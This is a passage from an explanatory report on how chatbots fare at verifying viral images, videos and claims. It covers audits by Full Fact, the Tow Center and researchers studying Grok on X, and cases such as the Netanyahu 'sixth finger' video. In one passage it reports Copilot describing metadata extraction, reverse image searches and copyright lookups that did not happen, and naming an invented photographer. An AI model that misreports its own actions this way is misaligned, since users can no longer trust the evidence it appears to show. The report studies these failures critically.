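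An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but did not explain why ChatGPT so rarely tells users this. By October 2026 people could use OpenAI Verify, a separate tool that reads invisible watermarks. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), a fact-checker used it to find a SynthID watermark in a viral video and establish that the video came from OpenAI's tools. The tool gave a much better answer than ChatGPT did in January, but users need to know which company's tool to try.

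### Errors that Full Fact recorded before publication

Full Fact has run a longer audit, using claims then circulating in Britain. From February 2026, its reporters drafted a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. They asked again afterwards to see whether the chatbots had picked up the fact check. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. The table sorts the 33 errors recorded before publication.

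| What the chatbots got wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an AI-generated or edited picture or video as real | 14 | A broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight |
| Linked real footage to the wrong event, place or date | 10 | Spanish football fans described as protesters in Albania |
| Took a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 | A scene from an Egyptian series described as an Israeli soldier |
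| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 | A 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates |
| Got a written claim or document wrong | 6 | King Charles intervening in London's affairs |

A perfect detector of AI content would have prevented fewer than half of these errors. To avoid the ten errors about real footage, a chatbot would have had to find out where and when each clip was filmed, as Full Fact's staff did for the footage of the women in Temboro.

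Google and OpenAI objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that most people never see. OpenAI also said that developer access differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. X did not respond.

The error counts partly support Google's point about old models. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was involved in seven of the 33 errors, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok was involved in 23 and ChatGPT in nine. But seven is still a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the real market fire AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article. Google also said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them on the Gemini website. Full Fact's articles were available to search by then, so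 the retest does not show how Gemini would have answered on the day a claim spread.

OpenAI's point about links is harder to judge. A chatbot that receives only a link may not see the picture and may be guessing from the text of the post. Someone who uploads a screenshot might get a better answer. But people paste links, and a chatbot that cannot open one should say so.

Publishing a fact check often helped. Every chatbot that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave the right answer afterwards. Others kept repeating their mistakes. Grok had attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, and after the fact check it dropped the remark but wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

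### Tracing genuine news photographs

According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each was real, and for its location, date and source. An answer counted as fully correct only if it had the right place, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) met that standard.

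GPT-5, the newest model in the test, was fully correct just over a quarter of the time. If each model received the same number of questions, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six together gave about three in 240 attempts.

A reverse image search engine compares a picture's colors, shapes and textures with the pictures in its database, and CJR notes that a fact-checker could have found the answers this way reasonably quickly. Most of the chatbots instead wrote a description of the picture and searched for matching text, but many pictures fit the same description. OpenAI's o4-mini-high matched a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco with one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok placed a photo of flooding in Valencia in Venice, Italy, because of a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it. Perplexity got the same photo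 right using a Spanish license plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water.

Every model also called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because such a striking scene would have appeared in the press and it could not find the image there. The photograph was available, but GPT-5 treated its failed search as evidence of missing coverage.

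Copilot's errors would have been especially hard for a user to catch. When asked about a photo of the earthquake in Myanmar, it reported extracting metadata that did not exist, running three reverse image searches and consulting US copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. These details could mislead readers who have learned to trust answers that show their evidence.

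These models are old, and newer ones seem less suspicious of real pictures. The general models in WildAIGC-Bench wrongly flagged 5.6% of photographs on average. Even the older models were of some use to trained investigators because they could read blurred signs and recognize landscapes or building styles, which helps with new pictures that search engines haven't indexed. Foeke Postma of Bellingcat told the Tow Center that they help him interpret details he might not notice immediately. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, values them mainly for clues that a person can then verify.

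### Failure rates and average accuracy

An audit can show that a chatbot fails on a particular kind of item, which may be reason enough for an editor to ban it for that purpose, but it can't show how accurate the chatbot is on average. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors it found could come from 100 answers or 1,000.

A published failure rate is a poor guide to average accuracy unless the test used a realistic mix of genuine and fabricated items. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 22% of fabricated videos, as Gemini did without the logo, and accepts 95% of genuine ones. If a tenth of the videos people ask about are fabricated, the chatbot will be right 88% of the time. If half are, it will be right less than 60% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise 88% accuracy for a chatbot that misses most fakes.

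Audit results also depend on scoring rules, as two audits from August 2026 show. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did well, although the AI summaries above some search engines' results deserved more caution. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is unhelpful but different from endorsing a falsehood.

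Both of these audits used written claims. They therefore say little about whether recent chatbots have become better at judging pictures and video.

### What people ask on X

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and colleagues have used these public exchanges to study fact-checking at scale. The latest version of their study, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), counts 1,555,275 English-language requests from February to September 2025 for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim.

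Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, found a wider gap on 100 posts, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

Grok's 57.9% agreement rate is not a direct measure of its accuracy, because the fact-checkers were sometimes wrong too. If there are three possible verdicts, and everyone's mistakes are independent and split equally between the two wrong verdicts, then the fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement with each other implies that each was right about 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% implies that it was right about 73% of the time. These assumptions are crude, since fact-checkers may disagree mainly about borderline posts, while Grok may sometimes get an easy one badly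 wrong. With only 188 posts, Grok's agreement rate is also uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so Grok could be clearly worse than a professional or slightly better.

Disagreements between the two chatbots give a more certain, if modest, lower bound on their error rate. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that one answered "true" and the other "false" on 13.6% of the posts both had rated. At least one must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts both had rated was at least 6.8%. The rate could be higher, since both could be wrong about the same post.

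Chatbots may do worse during breaking news. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's forensics lab, DFRLab, analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts.

### How little other checking there is

X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading. A note appears under the post if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Grok and Community Notes rarely cover the same posts. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. In about 18% of them, users asked Grok to verify something. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note. Of the posts they asked it to verify, about 10% received a note and 2.2%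 received one that raters found helpful.

Grok was also faster, usually replying within three minutes, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. In 85.7% of cases where a helpful note eventually appeared, somebody had already asked Grok. For most posts, then, Grok's answer was the first or only check on the page, with no correction from a volunteer if it was wrong. The harm from any one answer is limited, because the median reply had just 44 views.

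Wack and Warren took a random tenth of the messages sent to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Excluding deleted posts and replies left 29,294 posts, only 3.3% of which carried a visible Community Note. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true. By Grok's verdicts, people who doubted a post were about as likely to be doubting an accurate one as a false one.

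That figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, so the researchers checked it by giving Perplexity a sample of about 600 requests. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead would put the share judged true at 50.2%. Two AI systems that search the same web may make the same errors, but they would have to make a great many for the share that is actually true to be small.

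No other system on X is set up to confirm true posts. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in this collection were accurate, but X's rules kept all of those notes hidden. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm true claims either. True verdicts made up about 8% of the fact checks from 39 organizations. This matters because human fact checks in the experiment with political headlines helped mainly by raising belief in true stories.

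An audit that tests a chatbot only on fabricated items doesn't measure how often it rejects genuine ones. If half of the posts people doubt are true, wrongly rejecting genuine items does about as much damage as accepting fabricated items at the same rate.

About 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct", and someone looking at a strange video is more likely to type "is this real". Grok's answers also gave users little to check, since only 30.4% named a source or gave a link and 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches.

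### A war photograph that a detector called fake

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, Israeli government accounts posted a photograph that they said showed a baby's burned body. Jackson Hinkle, an influencer hostile to Israel, replied to one copy with a screenshot from AI or Not, a free online detector that had labeled the picture AI-generated. The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reports that a post with the screenshot drew more than 21 million views.

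The technology site 404 Media ran the picture through AI or Not and got the same result. The detector classified other pictures from the same government post as real, including one of the same body from another angle. Four other detectors classified the disputed photo as genuine. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tried AI or Not for *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* (2023), the tool no longer flagged the photo and displayed a warning about its poor quality. The tool's maker later changed the verdict to "inconclusive", explaining that somebody had compressed the picture and obscured identifying details.

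Hany Farid examined the photo for 404 Media and found no sign of AI. A table leg and a screw had clean, straight edges, which image generators drew badly at the time, and the shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and what looked like a gurney were all consistent with a light from above. "You can't just push a button to get an answer," Farid said. His own classifiers also labeled the photo real, but he did not base his conclusion on them.

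Atienza (2023), in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*, traced the original image to the Israeli prime minister's office. Other images of burned civilians came from an Israeli first responders' channel that Reuters and the Wall Street Journal had cited.

Farid's examination did the most to settle whether AI had made the picture. Tracing the picture showed who had released it, but a government at war is not a neutral source. The first responders' images showed that such deaths had occurred but did not confirm this one. Nobody established exactly what the photo showed. Farid said it wasn't obvious that it was a person and that a coroner would have to determine that.

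The same examination would be less conclusive today, because generators have become much better at straight lines and consistent shadows.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press conference. Millions saw a clip in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Many concluded that the video was AI-generated, and some that Netanyahu was dead. The next day, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2026), Grok told users that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this "a classic AI artifact". It added that it could find no matching original video.

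*No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) lists the original video, on the Government Press Office's YouTube channel, among the sources for PolitiFact's verdict. Newsweek reviewed the longer broadcast and saw five fingers, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). The supposed extra finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger.

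Long videos give viewers many chances to find an apparent flaw in real footage. Half an hour of video at 25 frames per second contains 45,000 frames. If a real hand looked malformed in one frame in 10,000, a viewer hunting for flaws could expect to find four or five. An oddity in a still from a video is therefore much weaker evidence of fabrication than the same oddity in a single photograph, and the obvious way to check it is to watch the frames before and after.

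Netanyahu then posted a video of himself ordering coffee and holding up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Grok called this video a deepfake too. Skeptics argued that the coffee should have spilled and that a computer screen in the shop showed the year 2024.

PolitiFact (2026) checked the scene against material from outside Netanyahu's office. The café had posted its own images of the visit. A video that a design studio published in September 2025 showed the same beams and shelves. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid cofounded, found no signs of AI in the sound or picture. The café's images are the strongest evidence, because the older video shows only that the place exists, and a forger could have copied the interior from it.

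Grok made the same mistake about a video of Netanyahu meeting the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. NDTV's *Sorry. You Blew It* quotes Huckabee's reply that the meeting was real: "I should know. I was there." Netanyahu's office couldn't end the rumor by releasing more footage, because anyone who thought the first video was fake could dismiss the next one too. Huckabee and the café could vouch for him independently of his office.
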